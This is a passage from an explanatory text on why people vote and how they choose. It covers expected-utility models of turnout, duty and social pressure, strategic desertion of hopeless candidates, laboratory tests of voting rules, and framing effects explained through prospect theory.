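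The philosopher Toby Ord turned this point into a proof, which Gelman (2024) discussed in *A new argument for estimating the probability that your vote will be decisive*. Ord assumes only that the forecast has a single peak, so that results become less likely the further they are from the most likely one. Suppose 100 million people vote and the underdog has a 20% chance of winning. The underdog can win by about 50 million different margins. A tie is closer to the most likely result than any of these wins, so it is at least as likely as their average probability, which is 0.2 divided by 50 million, or 1 in 250 million. The bound applies to a simple majority vote and becomes very small when the underdog has almost no chance, as in California.

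P also depends on how many other people vote. If everyone reasoned that voting was pointless and stayed home, a single ballot would decide the election, so staying home can't be the rational choice for everyone. Game theorists have built models in which each citizen takes this into account. According to Dowding, some of these models produce high turnout when citizens know one another's preferences and costs, but turnout collapses without that assumption.

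### What the formula gets right

Bernard Grofman, a political scientist, defends the formula as a theory of changes in turnout and not of its level. It predicts that turnout should rise when an election is close or important and fall when voting becomes more costly. Much of the evidence agrees. Dowding cites a count by André Blais in which 28 of 33 studies found higher turnout in closer elections. Poll taxes, literacy tests and difficult journeys to the polls reduce turnout, while automatic registration and weekend voting raise it. In Switzerland, postal voting raised it by about four percent, according to a review by Raeisi Sarkandiz (2025), *Are They Willing to Participate?*

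The effect of closeness is hard to isolate, however, because parties spend more money and knock on more doors in close races. The formula also predicts turnout in local elections poorly. A vote is far more likely to decide who becomes mayor than who becomes president, but fewer people vote in mayoral elections. A smaller B could explain this, but P is often thousands of times larger, and few people think the choice of president matters thousands of times more to them than the choice of mayor.

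According to Dowding, the studies show that P, B and C each affect turnout, but not that anyone votes because PB exceeds C.

### Duty, self-expression and the charge of circularity

In 1968 Riker and Ordeshook added a fourth term:

PB − C + D > 0

D stands for the satisfaction of voting itself, whoever wins. It includes the satisfaction of doing one's duty and declaring support for a party or the political system. If Ruth would pay $12 to avoid the guilt of staying home, D is 12, and she votes even if P is zero.

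Downs had suggested something similar, that people vote partly to keep democracy from collapsing. But as Wolfinger (1992) points out in *The Rational Citizen Faces Election Day*, a citizen enjoys democracy's survival whether or not she helps, so that benefit, like B, gives her little reason to vote. Riker and Ordeshook's D does give her a reason, because she gets the feeling of having voted only by voting.

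If D accounts for most voting, people with a strong sense of duty should vote in landslides as well as in close races, and the other terms should matter mainly to everyone else. Dowding reports two findings that fit this. Brian Barry, a political theorist, recalculated Riker and Ordeshook's survey data and found that the closeness of the race had its greatest effect on people with a weaker sense of obligation. Stephen Knack found that rain keeps people at home only if their sense of civic duty is low.

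Geoffrey Brennan and Loren Lomasky developed the expressive side of D in *Democracy and Decision* (1993). They compared voters to fans at a match, who don't expect their cheering to decide the result. Their account predicts high turnout where a candidate or cause excites people, even if the result is certain. It also implies that people may vote for a policy they would reject if the choice were theirs alone. Suppose the hospital tax would cost Omar $500, and his chance of deciding the town's election is 1 in 10,000. Voting for the tax then costs him an average of 5 cents, so he may do it if feeling generous is worth 10 cents to him.

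Dowding doubts that the wish to express a preference fully explains why people vote. People get upset when they learn that officials failed to count their ballots, even though they have already expressed themselves by voting. Many also want to keep their votes secret, and some vote tactically for a candidate who is not their favourite.

Donald Green and Ian Shapiro, in *Pathologies of Rational Choice Theory* (1994), made turnout one of their main examples of how economic theories of politics go wrong. They accused theorists of adjusting their assumptions after each failure until no behaviour could count against the theory. The D term is an obvious target for this criticism, because defenders added it to a theory that predicted almost no one would vote and made it just large enough to account for the millions who did. Barry had already objected that if people vote because they get satisfaction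 from voting, an economic model has nothing left to explain.

Johnson (1996), in *How Not to Criticize Rational Choice Theory*, replied that researchers can predict almost nothing from consistency of choice until they specify what people want, what they know and what constrains them. If such a model fails, Johnson argued, researchers should revise those details and keep the assumption of rationality, because nobody can make sense of people's actions without attributing consistent beliefs and desires to them. Johnson added that Green and Shapiro offered no rival theory. Dowding answers that D does yield predictions. If a society's sense of duty weakens, turnout should fall. He thinks critics who object to counting duty as utility confuse maximising utility with pursuing self-interest.

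Johnson's reply defends the practice of revising models, but it also means that no level of turnout could show that voters are irrational. Dowding's reply is stronger if researchers can measure D, the benefit of voting itself, without looking at who voted. Riker and Ordeshook tried to do this with four survey questions about citizens' duty, but Wolfinger found them badly suited to the task. One asked whether voting matters when your party has no chance of winning, and another whether it matters when so many other people vote. A person who answers no may have a weak sense of duty, or may simply understand that one vote is very unlikely to decide the result.

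### Voting for other people's sake

Aaron Edlin, Andrew Gelman and Noah Kaplan, in *Voting as a Rational Choice* (2007), left out D and enlarged B. They counted what a victory would bring to everyone the voter cares about:

B = B<sub>self</sub> + αN·B<sub>soc</sub>

B<sub>self</sub> is the voter's own benefit, B<sub>soc</sub> is the average benefit to each other person, N is the number of people affected, and α is how much she values a dollar for a stranger compared with a dollar for herself.

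Suppose Ruth thinks the better president would be worth $100 to the average American, and she values a stranger's dollar at ten cents. With 300 million Americans, the second part of B is 0.1 × 300 million × $100, or $3 billion. Her own $5,000 hardly matters beside it. A 1 in 60 million chance of producing that benefit is worth $50 to her, five times the cost of voting. In New Mexico, her vote is worth $300.

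Edlin and colleagues write P, the probability that one vote decides the election, as K/n, where n is the number of voters and K measures how competitive the election is. K is about 10 in a close race, so with 100 million voters P is 1 in 10 million. A larger country has a smaller P but more people to benefit, and for an altruistic voter the two effects roughly cancel. A selfish voter's expected benefit falls by about nine tenths when the electorate grows tenfold. The evidence on size fits the altruistic version better, since of the 13 studies Dowding cites on whether smaller electorates vote at higher rates, seven found that they do and six that they do not. The model also implies a limit to how far turnout can fall, because each person who stays home makes the remaining votes more likely to decide the result.

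This result depends heavily on the assumption that Ruth knows which candidate is better for the country. If she is only 60% sure, and a wrong choice would do as much harm as a right one would do good, the average benefit falls from $100 to $20 a person. The value of her vote then falls from $50 to $10, which is what voting costs her.

The calculation also does not easily explain turnout in safe states. At Wyoming's 2016 odds of casting the deciding vote, a chance of gaining $3 billion is worth 10 cents, yet most of the state's eligible citizens voted. In an essay for the American Statistical Association, Gelman conceded that voting for president may not be worth the time in Utah, Wyoming or Massachusetts, though he added that close local races might make the trip worthwhile. He has also written that he doesn't think people vote because of this kind of reasoning. The calculation shows that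 a public-spirited citizen can have a good reason to vote in a close, important election, but not that actual voters have that reason in mind.

### Avoiding the worst regret

In 1974 John Ferejohn and Morris Fiorina proposed dropping P. They argued that voters cannot calculate the probability of a tie and should instead use *minimax regret*, a rule from Savage for choosing without probabilities. *Is Minimax Regret Applicable to Voting Decisions?* defines the regret of an action as the difference between its result and the best result the person could have achieved had she known the facts in advance. The rule is to pick the action whose greatest possible regret is smallest.

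| | Her vote would decide the election | Her vote would not decide it |
|---|---|---|
| Ruth votes | No regret | $10 |
| Ruth stays home | $4,990 | No regret |

Ruth's greatest possible regret is $10 if she votes and $4,990 if she stays home, so under this rule she should vote. So should almost everyone with a preference, because the rule gives a tie the same weight as a landslide, even though a tie is far less likely.

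Ignoring probabilities is also the minimax regret rule's main weakness. If probabilities don't matter, close elections should not draw more voters than one-sided ones. Beck (1975) objects in *The Paradox of Minimax Regret* that voters do know something about the probabilities, even if imperfectly. The economist Gordon Tullock pointed out that most American states allow write-in votes and that he most wanted to see himself as president. Under the rule, he should always vote and write in his own name. The rule could equally keep Ruth at home, since her greatest regret might be a fatal accident on the way to the polls, which some writers have estimated is more likely than casting the decisive vote.

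### Mistaking a sign for a cause

In 1984 the psychologists George Quattrone and Amos Tversky tested whether people treat a decision that is only a *sign* of an outcome as if it were a *cause*. If Ruth decides to vote, that is a sign that people like her are voting too, since they have similar reasons. But her decision doesn't cause them to vote.

According to Wikisum's *Quattrone and Tversky*, a student summary of the paper, participants imagined supporting Party A in a fictional state. Each of its two parties had 4 million supporters, and there were 4 million independents. One group read that both parties' supporters would turn out at equal rates, so the independents would decide the election. The other group read that the independents would split evenly, so the party whose supporters turned out in greater numbers would win. An individual's chance of casting the decisive vote was negligible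 in both cases. But the second group was more willing to vote and more likely to think their decision would affect whether other supporters of Party A voted. Quattrone and Tversky called this the *voter's illusion*.

The participants only imagined an election, so the result is little evidence of how many real voters think this way. In the paper's other experiment, which measured actual behaviour, participants held an arm in ice-cold water for as long as they could, exercised, and then repeated the test. Half had been told that people with healthy hearts tolerate cold better after exercise, and half the opposite. Most changed how long they held out in the direction that suggested a healthy heart, although this could not make their hearts healthier.

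Some theorists deny that this is an error. The political scientist Robert Grafstein applies *evidential decision theory*, which says a person should choose the act that would give her the best evidence of a good result, whether or not the act helps cause that result. Under that theory, Ruth's vote counts for more because it is evidence that many like-minded people are voting. Dowding objects that if a colleague resembles you, your favourite route to work is a good guide to which route he will take, but you can't make him go for a walk by going for one yourself. The objection is persuasive as long as the purpose of voting is to bring about a result, even though the illusion may help a party whose supporters all share it.

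### Learning from wins and losses

Jonathan Bendor, Daniel Diermeier and Michael Ting (2003) built a model in which voters calculate nothing. Each person has a propensity to vote and an *aspiration level*, the payoff she regards as satisfactory. After an election, she becomes more likely to repeat her choice to vote or abstain if her payoff was above that level, and less likely if it was below. Her aspiration level also moves towards the payoffs she gets.

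Suppose a victory is worth 1 to each of the winning party's supporters, voting costs 0.25, and everyone's aspiration level is 0.5.

| | Voted | Stayed home |
|---|---|---|
| Winning side | 0.75, satisfied | 1, satisfied |
| Losing side | −0.25, dissatisfied | 0, dissatisfied |

If nobody votes at first, the model's small element of chance eventually leads someone to vote, and her party wins by one vote. The supporters of the losing party stayed home and got 0, so many of them vote next time. Their side then wins, which encourages those who voted to do so again. The other party's abstainers are now dissatisfied, and many of them begin to vote. Turnout does not keep climbing, because losing also discourages some voters and winning encourages some abstainers to keep staying home. In simulations it settled at about half the electorate, however large the electorate was, since P plays no part in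 anyone's learning.

Dowding thinks the model fits individuals badly. It wrongly predicts that people who stayed home and whose side lost will almost always vote next time, and that people who voted and whose side lost will almost never vote again. He also argues that the model's citizens make the same mistake as people with the voter's illusion, because they credit their own behaviour with a result that it almost never causes. In terms of ecological rationality, learning from success works poorly for elections, though it works well for choosing a restaurant.

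James Fowler made a related criticism in *Habitual Voting and Behavioral Turnout* (2006). Many citizens vote in nearly every election and many others in almost none, whereas people in the model vote about half the time. Fowler traced this to the learning rule. Suppose success moves a person a tenth of the way towards certain voting, and failure a tenth of the way towards certain abstention. Someone whose propensity to vote is 0.9 then gains only 0.01 from a success but loses 0.09 from a failure, so she soon drifts back to the middle. Fowler changed the rule so that the step size no longer depended on the starting point. His version kept turnout high and produced habitual voters and abstainers. It explains how habits could persist, but it still relies on citizens drawing a false lesson from each election.

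### The Michigan letters

All these accounts explain voting by something in the voter or the election. Wolfinger complained that theorists had overlooked a more concrete reason to vote: in the United States, ballots are secret, but records of who voted are public. He and Steven Rosenstone had found that where politicians hand out jobs, turnout among public employees was up to 13 percentage points higher than among public employees elsewhere. People who owed their jobs to a party had reason to worry that it would find out if they stayed home.

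*Social Pressure and Voter Turnout* (2008) reports an experiment in which Alan Gerber, Donald Green and Christopher Larimer tested a much milder form of pressure before Michigan's August 2006 primary. They randomly assigned about 180,000 households to receive one of four letters or none, with 20,000 households for each letter, and then checked official records to see who had voted.

| Letter | Turnout |
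|---|---|
| None | 29.7% |
| Reminded people of their civic duty | 31.5% |
| Also told them that researchers would study whether they voted | 32.2% |
| Showed the household's own voting record | 34.5% |
| Showed the household's and the neighbours' voting records | 37.8% |

The last two letters also promised an updated list after the election, so recipients of the final letter knew their neighbours would see whether they had voted. That letter raised turnout by 8.1 percentage points, more than four times as much as the appeal to duty alone.

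The experiment fits a version of the D term in which duty depends heavily on other people's approval. Because none of the letters made a tie more likely, gave anyone a bigger stake in the result or shortened the journey to the polls, the experiment does not fit accounts based on P or on concern for the country, and it does not support minimax regret or the adaptive model. It also answers part of the criticism that Green had made with Shapiro, because the researchers deliberately changed the pressure to vote and observed the effect, rather than inferring the pressure from turnout. But primaries draw few voters, and more than six in ten recipients of the strongest letter still did not vote. Shame might increase turnout less in a presidential election, when most people who respond to it may already be voting.

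A Michigan resident who votes to avoid embarrassment is rational on the economists' general definition, which counts avoiding embarrassment as a benefit. Downs's narrower definition would count her as irrational, like the husband who votes to avoid his wife's tantrum.

### Recent evidence on pressure and closeness

*Voting to Tell Others* (DellaVigna and colleagues, 2017) used later experiments to estimate the effect of social pressure on voting. Surveyors went door to door asking people whether they had voted, and the researchers varied whether a flyer warned people of the question and what they would gain by lying. They estimated that being able to tell others that one had voted was worth about $15 in the 2010 congressional elections and raised turnout by about 2 percentage points. The $15 is enough to cover Ruth's hour at the polls, but the 2 points are only a small part of turnout.

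Researchers have also tested directly whether close elections raise turnout. In *One in a Million*, Gerber and colleagues (2020) showed voters polls that suggested either a close or a one-sided race in the 2010 elections for state governor. The polls changed voters' beliefs, but those who came to expect a close race were no more likely to vote. A larger experiment in 2014 also found little effect. But Leonardo Bursztyn and colleagues found that turnout in Swiss referendums rose immediately after the release of a poll showing a close result, and rose most where newspapers covered the polls most. Closeness may raise turnout mainly by getting people to talk about the vote, and much less by raising their private estimates of P, the chance that their ballot decides the result.

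The 2010 participants also greatly overestimated the chance of a very close election, and Blais had found that people overestimate their own chance of being decisive. This is a mistake by the standard of rational expectations. But it does not seem to be what brings people to the polls, since changing their beliefs about closeness barely changed their behaviour. A resource-rational citizen might not correct it, because working out P would take Ruth longer than voting.

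Some economists now leave P, the probability that one ballot decides the result, out of their models of large elections. *On the Representativeness of Voter Turnout* (Kaplow and Kominers 2020) models the decision to vote as depending only on the direct costs and benefits of voting itself. The important question for democracy is then whether voters want the same things from government as nonvoters.

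## Abandoning a favourite who cannot win

Suppose a third candidate, Park, enters the race for mayor, and Ruth likes Park best. Her expected utility is 8 if Park wins, 5.2 if Moreno wins and 4.2 if Hale wins. The town uses *plurality rule*, under which each voter picks one candidate and the candidate with the most votes wins, even without a majority. In the last poll, Hale has 42%, Moreno 40% and Park 18%.

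Ruth's vote affects her only if it changes the winner. The table uses made-up probabilities, in which a tie between Hale and Moreno is much more likely than a tie between any other pair.

| Ruth votes for | Possible effect | Chance | Gain to Ruth | Chance × gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Park | Park wins instead of Hale | 1 in 1,000,000 | 3.8 | 0.0000038 |
| Park | Park wins instead of Moreno | 1 in 1,000,000 | 2.8 | 0.0000028 |
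| Moreno | Moreno wins instead of Hale | 1 in 1,000 | 1.0 | 0.0010000 |
| Moreno | Moreno wins instead of Park | 1 in 1,000,000 | −2.8 | −0.0000028 |

A vote for Moreno is worth about 150 times as much to Ruth as a vote for Park, so she should abandon Park, her favourite. Both values are tiny, but she is already at the polling station and only has to pick the larger. Staying with Park would make sense if the chance of swinging the result from Hale to Moreno were less than about nine times the chance of each other swing.

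A *strategic* voter casts the ballot that benefits her most, given how she expects others to vote, while a *sincere* voter always votes for her favourite. The two often vote alike, because a strategic voter has no reason to abandon a favourite who is among the leaders.

### Duverger's law

In the 1950s the French political scientist Maurice Duverger observed that plurality rule tends to produce two large parties, while proportional representation encourages many. The claim about plurality rule became known as *Duverger's law*. *Strategic, sincere, and heuristic voting under four election rules* (Van der Straeten, Laslier and colleagues, 2010) describes the two reasons Duverger gave. The mechanical reason is that a party that comes third everywhere wins no seats, however many votes it gets. The psychological reason is that voters expect this and abandon the party.

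Economists and political scientists explain the psychological effect with the reasoning in Ruth's table. If enough of Park's supporters reason as she does, Park's support collapses and only two candidates remain in contention. A theorem in *Trembling toward Duverger* (2026) gives conditions under which this happens in a single step. In the model, all voters reconsider their votes at once after seeing the last count, and each allows for a small chance that others will make mistakes when voting. If the second candidate is at least two votes ahead of the third, or the gap between the first two is an even number, the leaders' supporters keep their votes, the third candidate's supporters all switch to whichever leader they prefer, and nobody wants to switch again.

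### What Simon thought did the explaining

Herbert Simon used this argument in 1985 to ask how much of the explanation comes from the idea that voters are rational. Simon found four assumptions in it about the voter. In Ruth's case they are:

1. She ranks the candidates and wants to elect one as high on her ranking as possible.
2. She believes that one vote may decide the election.
3. She has a view of each candidate's chances and is confident in it.
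4. She does not care much about showing the public that Park has support.

If any of these conditions fails, Ruth may have no reason to abandon Park. The fourth, for example, fails if voting for Park gives her satisfaction. Even if that satisfaction is worth only 0.001 on her scale, a thousandth of the difference between Moreno and Hale, she should vote for Park. She still maximises expected utility, and only her utilities have changed.

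Downs had ruled out such motives by requiring that a rational voter use the ballot to select a government. Simon replied that this requirement has nothing to do with the usual definition of rationality. He thought it at least as realistic to treat a vote as an expression of preference, because a voter can be sure of adding one to her candidate's total but can rarely expect to change the result. She might also reasonably believe that a good showing now will help Park's party win later.

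Simon called such additions *auxiliary assumptions*, meaning assumptions about people's goals, beliefs or limits that a theorist must add before "people are rational" predicts anything. He found the same pattern in economics. John Maynard Keynes explained unemployment partly by assuming that workers mistake a rise in their money wages for a rise in what those wages will buy. Robert Lucas explained booms and slumps by assuming that businesses mistake a general rise in prices for a rise in their own industry's prices. In both theories people pursue their interests sensibly apart from one confusion, which produces the result.

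The principle of maximising utility is still needed, because the four assumptions determine Ruth's vote only if she acts on them. But she may be maximising utility whether she deserts Park or stays. To know why voters desert a favourite, or whether they are right to, we have to find out what they want and believe.

### How many voters desert

The political scientist William Riker thought the evidence for large-scale strategic voting was undeniable. Stephen Fisher, who reviewed the British evidence, concluded that no real voter fits the theoretical model of someone who cares only about the result of the current election. Published estimates of strategic voting range from almost nobody to most of the electorate, largely because researchers count different things.

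After Canada's 2021 election, the polling firm Research Co. asked people whether they had voted for the local candidate best placed to defeat a party they disliked, "even if the candidate they voted for was not their first preference". According to Cult MTL's *1 in 2 Canadians voted strategically in last week's federal election* (2021), 49% said they had. But people who disliked the Conservatives and voted for a Liberal they would have chosen anyway could also answer yes to this question.

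Kawai and Watanabe (2013), in *Inferring Strategic Voting*, used Japanese election results to distinguish strategic voting from desertion (voting for someone other than one's favourite). They estimated that between 63% and 85% of voters were strategic, but that only 1.4% to 4.2% of these, or fewer than 4 in 100 of all voters, deserted their favourite. They point out that earlier researchers had measured only desertion and called it strategic voting.

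In Germany, where people cast one vote for a local candidate and another for a party, *On the Extent of Strategic Voting* (Spenkuch, 2013) estimates that about 35% of voters whose favourite has no chance vote for someone else. This is compatible with the Japanese figure because it excludes everyone whose favourite could win. If a tenth of voters preferred a hopeless candidate and 35% of them deserted, the deserters would be 3.5% of all voters. Some studies also overcount strategic voters. Meffert et al. (2011) found that most votes for a party other than the voter's favourite were not strategic.

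By the German estimate, nearly two thirds of these voters stay loyal to a candidate who cannot win, whereas almost all of them would leave if they followed Ruth's calculation. In *Expressive vs. strategic voters*, Spenkuch (2018) compared two theories, that voters get satisfaction from supporting their favourite and that they care only about affecting the result. The first might explain the loyal voters, but Spenkuch found that neither could account for the main features of the German data.

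French elections show that such loyalty can help elect a candidate further from the voter's own politics. The top two candidates in the first round always qualify for the second, and a third qualifies with the votes of more than 12.5% of registered citizens. *Expressive Voting and Its Cost* (Pons and Tricaud, 2018) compared races in which the third candidate narrowly passed that threshold with races in which the third candidate narrowly missed it. *Expressive voting and its consequences*, a note from the policy institute IPP, reports that a third candidate raised turnout by 7.8 percentage points and took 6.9 points from the top two. In 19.2% of elections, this caused the defeat of whichever of the top two was politically closer to the third.

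Some of these voters may have believed that the third candidate could win, contrary to Simon's third assumption. Others may have cared more about showing support than about which leading candidate won, contrary to his fourth. In either case, the result does not show that they failed to maximise expected utility.

Vote totals also don't show why voters left a party, since a New Democrat who votes Liberal to stop the Conservatives casts the same ballot as one who now likes the Liberals better. In Canada's 2025 election, the left-wing New Democratic Party fell to 6% of the vote and seven seats. Experts interviewed by The Maple thought strategic voting had increased support for the two largest parties, particularly the Liberals, but an opinion piece, The Hill Times' *Autopsy on the NDP election flop*, attributed the collapse to voters' distrust of the party on the economy.

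British voters currently have trouble meeting Simon's third assumption, because many can no longer tell which two parties lead in their constituency. Labour and the Conservatives were the top two in 82% of seats in 2017 and in almost half in 2024. Survation's *Who's in Second Place?* (2026) estimates from a poll of 8,124 adults that they would now be the top two in only 10%. Even so, YouGov's *What is the tactical voting landscape in September 2026?* (2026) reports more pro-Labour tactical voting than in February.

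### When the calculation gets harder

Laboratory researchers can fix most of Simon's assumptions in advance. They can pay participants according to who wins, which settles what the participants want, and show them earlier results, which gives them a basis for their beliefs. They can then vary how hard it is to work out the best vote.

The economists' definition assumes that calculation takes no time or effort, so people with the same goals and information should vote strategically however complicated the voting rule is. The cognitive-science definition allows for people's limited time and computing power, so they should calculate when it is easy and use simpler methods when it is not.

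Van der Straeten and colleagues tested this with 734 participants in Lille, Montreal and Paris. Groups of 21 or 63 people elected one of five candidates, who stood at positions 1, 6, 10, 14 and 19 on a line from 0 to 20. Each participant received a random position on the same line. Each group held four elections in a row under each voting rule, and the researchers announced every candidate's score after each election. At the end, they drew one election at random and paid each participant 20 euros (or Canadian dollars) minus the distance between the participant's position and the winner's.

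Every group voted under both plurality rule and a two-round rule, in which the top two candidates go to a runoff unless one wins a majority in the first round. The researchers compared people's first-round votes with four models. In the sincere model, people vote for the nearest candidate. In the strategic model, they maximise their expected payment and are assumed to anticipate other people's votes almost exactly. The other two models are heuristics, in which people vote for the nearest of the top two or the top three candidates.

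| Share of votes each model predicted correctly | Plurality, 1st election | Plurality, 4th election | Two rounds, 1st election | Two rounds, 4th election |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sincere | 69% | 45% | 74% | 55% |
| Strategic | 54% | 87% | 54% | 63% |
| Top two | 50% | 80% | 43% | 67% |
| Top three | 68% | 67% | 64% | 76% |

In plurality elections, people voted sincerely at first but learned within a few elections to abandon weak candidates, and by the fourth election the strategic model predicted their votes best. The top-three heuristic was the best predictor in two-round elections.

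The percentages are not perfectly comparable, because the researchers could test each model only where it predicted a single choice. In two-round elections, the strategic model did so for 574 of 2,936 votes. A cleaner test uses only the cases in which the strategic and sincere models predicted different votes. In those cases, participants placed between the centre and the extremes made the strategic choice 79 of 147 times under plurality and 17 of 91 times under two rounds.

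Most of those 91 cases involved someone at position 7 or 13. A person at 7 earns 19 if the moderate left candidate wins, 17 if the centrist does and 13 if the moderate right candidate does. The centrist would beat either moderate in a runoff, while a runoff between the two moderates would be a toss-up, worth 16 to her on average. She should therefore vote for the centrist to get him into the runoff, even though her favourite is a strong candidate too. Few people did this. Risk aversion can't explain why, since voting for the centrist was also the safer choice. Carelessness is also an unlikely explanation, because 94% of votes were correct in the runoffs, where the choice was obvious.

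Some groups also tried *approval voting*, in which people may vote for as many candidates as they like. Strategic voting is then easy. A strategic voter approves every candidate they prefer to the likely winner, and approves the likely winner only if they prefer him to the runner-up. The strategic model predicted 87% of these decisions, compared with 63% for always guessing that people approve nobody.

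The economists' prediction failed when the calculation became difficult, and the prediction based on people's limited mental capacity was correct. An economist could add the effort of calculation to the theory, but that would mean adopting the cognitive scientists' definition.

Evidence from real two-round elections fits the idea that voters follow a simple rule of ignoring hopeless candidates, whether or not there is a runoff. Niou (2001) showed that, in theory, strategic voting is needed less often with a runoff than under plurality, and campaigners for runoffs often claim that people can vote for their true favourite in the first round. But *Is there more strategic voting under plurality or majority runoff?* (2023; published in a journal in December 2025) used surveys of 74,063 people in 51 presidential elections and found at least as much desertion in first rounds as under plurality.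 In *Voter Beliefs and Strategic Voting in Two-Round Elections*, Plutowski, Weitz-Shapiro and Winters studied Brazil's 2018 election, which had thirteen candidates, and also found that voters moved from weak candidates to strong ones about as often as in single-round elections.

### Ranking the candidates

The hardest rule in the experiment was *instant-runoff voting*, in which voters rank all the candidates. Officials repeatedly eliminate the candidate with the fewest first places and transfer each of those ballots to the next remaining candidate on it. Van der Straeten and colleagues knew of no practical way to work out the best strategic ballot with five candidates, so they tested only the sincere model. In 91% of pairs of candidates, people ranked the one nearer to their own position higher. The researchers concluded that people vote sincerely when strategy is too hard.

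That conclusion may be too strong. With five candidates there are ten pairs, so if every voter swapped one neighbouring pair, 90% of pairs would still be in the right order but no ballot would be sincere. Dellis and Kröger (2024), in *How Do People Vote Under Instant Runoff Voting?*, found that such swaps are common. Their 104 participants ranked three or four candidates after seeing the ballots of three computerised voters, so they did not have to guess how others would vote. They used both instant-runoff voting and the simpler *Borda count*, which gives a candidate a point for every rival ranked below him.

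Under the Borda count, 49% of ballots were the best possible, compared with 35% under instant runoff. The 35% seems to have been largely luck, because people cast the same ballots 34% of the time when they were not the best. Only 20% of instant-runoff ballots were sincere, while 39% swapped the voter's first and second choices. In one situation where a sincere ranking was the only best ballot under both rules, more than half of participants cast it under the Borda count, but only 22% did under instant runoff.

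Swapping the top two resembles what voters sensibly do under plurality when their favourite cannot win, so participants may have applied a useful habit in a setting it did not suit. In the terms of Gigerenzer's group, the rule was no longer ecologically rational.

Whether these shortcuts are resource-rational depends on how much voters lose by using them. In the two-round elections, the voter at position 7 gave up about 1 euro by ignoring the centrist when her vote mattered. Since only one election in eight or twelve counted for payment, the loss averaged 13 cents at most, which may not have been worth a complicated calculation. The choices of the instant-runoff participants are harder to defend. Dellis and Kröger found that they would have earned more by submitting the same ballots they had cast under the Borda count, so they were capable of a better method. They saw the result of every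 vote and repeated each situation, yet their earnings under instant runoff did not improve with experience.

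## Choosing differently when the same policy is reworded

People who vote when a tie is almost impossible, or who stay loyal to a hopeless candidate, may still be maximising expected utility, because they may have goals the observer left out. Quattrone and Tversky (1988), in *Contrasting Rational and Psychological Analyses of Political Choice*, looked for choices that no extra goal could explain. According to Wikisum, they asked undergraduates at Stanford and Berkeley hypothetical questions about candidates and policies, and gave different groups slightly different versions.

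In one question, students chose between two economic programmes. One group read how many workers would be unemployed under each, and the other read how many would have jobs.

| Programme | Inflation | Version 1 | Chose it | Version 2 | Chose it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| J | 12% | 10% unemployment | 36% | 90% employment | 54% |
| K | 17% | 5% unemployment | 64% | 95% employment | 46% |

The programmes are the same in both versions, but support for K was 18 percentage points lower when the question mentioned employment.

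Quattrone and Tversky got a similar result with a real proposal, the Equal Rights Amendment to the US Constitution. As Sahn, Stoker and Lerman recount in *Equivalency Framing of Problems and Policy Solutions*, participants read that the amendment's supporters thought it would either "improve the rights of women" or help eliminate discrimination against women. More people supported it when they read the second description.

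Researchers call such differences *framing effects*. They also use the term when two messages stress different facts or arguments, but then a change of mind is easy to justify. It is harder to justify when both wordings describe exactly the same thing.

### Why no utility function allows the reversal

Whatever Ruth thinks of inflation and unemployment, expected utility theory assigns one number for her to 10% unemployment with 12% inflation and another to 5% with 17%. If she prefers K in the first version and J in the second, K's number must be higher than J's in the first and lower in the second. That is impossible, because the outcomes, and therefore the numbers, are the same in both versions. Her attitude to risk cannot explain the switch, because neither programme involves any risk. The switch violates *invariance*, which requires that preferences not depend on how the options are described.

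No student saw both versions, so the experiment did not show that any particular student was inconsistent. But if the two groups were alike, the same share of each should have preferred K. Leaving chance aside, at least 18 in every 100 students would have chosen K in the first version and J in the second.

A student who was exactly indifferent between J and K could choose differently depending on the wording without being inconsistent. But if K's inflation were 17.1% instead of 17%, that student would have to prefer J in both versions. It would be a strange coincidence if 18% of the students were exactly indifferent at 17%.

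Adding a sense of duty made turnout rational, but a similar addition doesn't make it rational to switch programmes when the wording changes. Suppose Ruth comes from a family of trade unionists and gets satisfaction worth 2 from supporting whichever programme creates more jobs. That adds 2 to K's number in both versions, which may change the programme she prefers but cannot make her prefer a different one in each version. The same is true of party loyalty, concern for the poor or any other goal that concerns the programmes themselves.

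An economist could still call Ruth's choices consistent by assuming that her satisfaction depends on the words. Perhaps she feels heartless when she chooses "10% unemployment" but not when she chooses "90% employment". But this kind of assumption could make any reversal count as consistent, just as Downs feared that every vote would count as rational if every motive did. It also implies that Ruth would accept a worse economy to avoid an unpleasant word, and few people would say they want that.

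### Reference points and ratios

Tversky and the psychologist Daniel Kahneman had published a rival account of choice, *prospect theory*, in 1979. It makes these claims:

- People judge outcomes as gains or losses from a *reference point*, which is often the present situation.
- A loss hurts more than an equal gain pleases, which is called *loss aversion*.
- Each additional unit of gain or loss matters less than the one before.
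- People give small probabilities too much weight and most others too little.

A simple curve shows how the first three claims produce framing effects. Let a gain of x be worth √x and a loss of x be worth −2√x. In Kahneman and Tversky's best-known question, a disease threatens to kill 600 people. One programme saves 200 for certain, and the other has a one-in-three chance of saving everyone and otherwise saves no one. If Ruth thinks about lives saved, the sure programme is worth √200, or 14.1, and the gamble is worth a third of √600, or 8.2. If she thinks about deaths, the sure programme means 400 deaths, worth −40, and the gamble means a two-in-three chance of 600 deaths, worth −32.7. On this curve, she would prefer the sure programme when thinking about lives saved and the gamble when thinking about deaths. In the original study, 72% chose the sure programme when the question was worded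 in terms of lives saved, but only 22% did when it was worded in terms of deaths.

The question about programmes J and K involves no gamble. Quattrone and Tversky explained the responses by people's sensitivity to ratios. Unemployment of 10% is twice as high as 5%, but 95% employment is only about a twentieth higher than 90%, so the same five points look larger when described as unemployment. The square-root curve gives the same result. On that curve, the difference between 5% and 10% unemployment is √10 − √5, or 0.93, while the difference between 90% and 95% employment is only 0.26. The extra inflation under K, from 12% to 17%, counts for 0.66 against it in both versions. The curve therefore favours K when the question is worded in terms of unemployment and J when it is worded in terms of employment.

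### Safe incumbents and risky challengers

Prospect theory also predicts that people avoid risks when they expect a gain and take them when they expect a loss. Quattrone and Tversky found this pattern in choices between candidates and thought it might help incumbents in normal times and challengers in bad times.

In one of their scenarios, an incumbent would continue existing policies, while economists disagree about whether the challenger's plans would bring growth or decline. Suppose average income will be $50,000 under the incumbent, and either $40,000 or $60,000, with equal probability, under the challenger. If similar countries have an average income of $40,000, voters may take that as their reference point. The incumbent then offers a sure gain of $10,000 and the challenger an even chance of gaining $20,000 or nothing. On the square-root curve, counting in thousands, the incumbent scores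 higher, 3.2 to 2.2. If similar countries average $60,000, the incumbent offers a sure loss of $10,000 and the challenger an even chance of losing $20,000 or nothing, so the challenger scores higher, −4.5 to −6.3.

This is weaker evidence against expected utility theory than the programme question, because the two scenarios differ in more than their wording. A voter who cares how her country compares with its neighbours faces different outcomes in each, so a fixed utility function could produce the switch.

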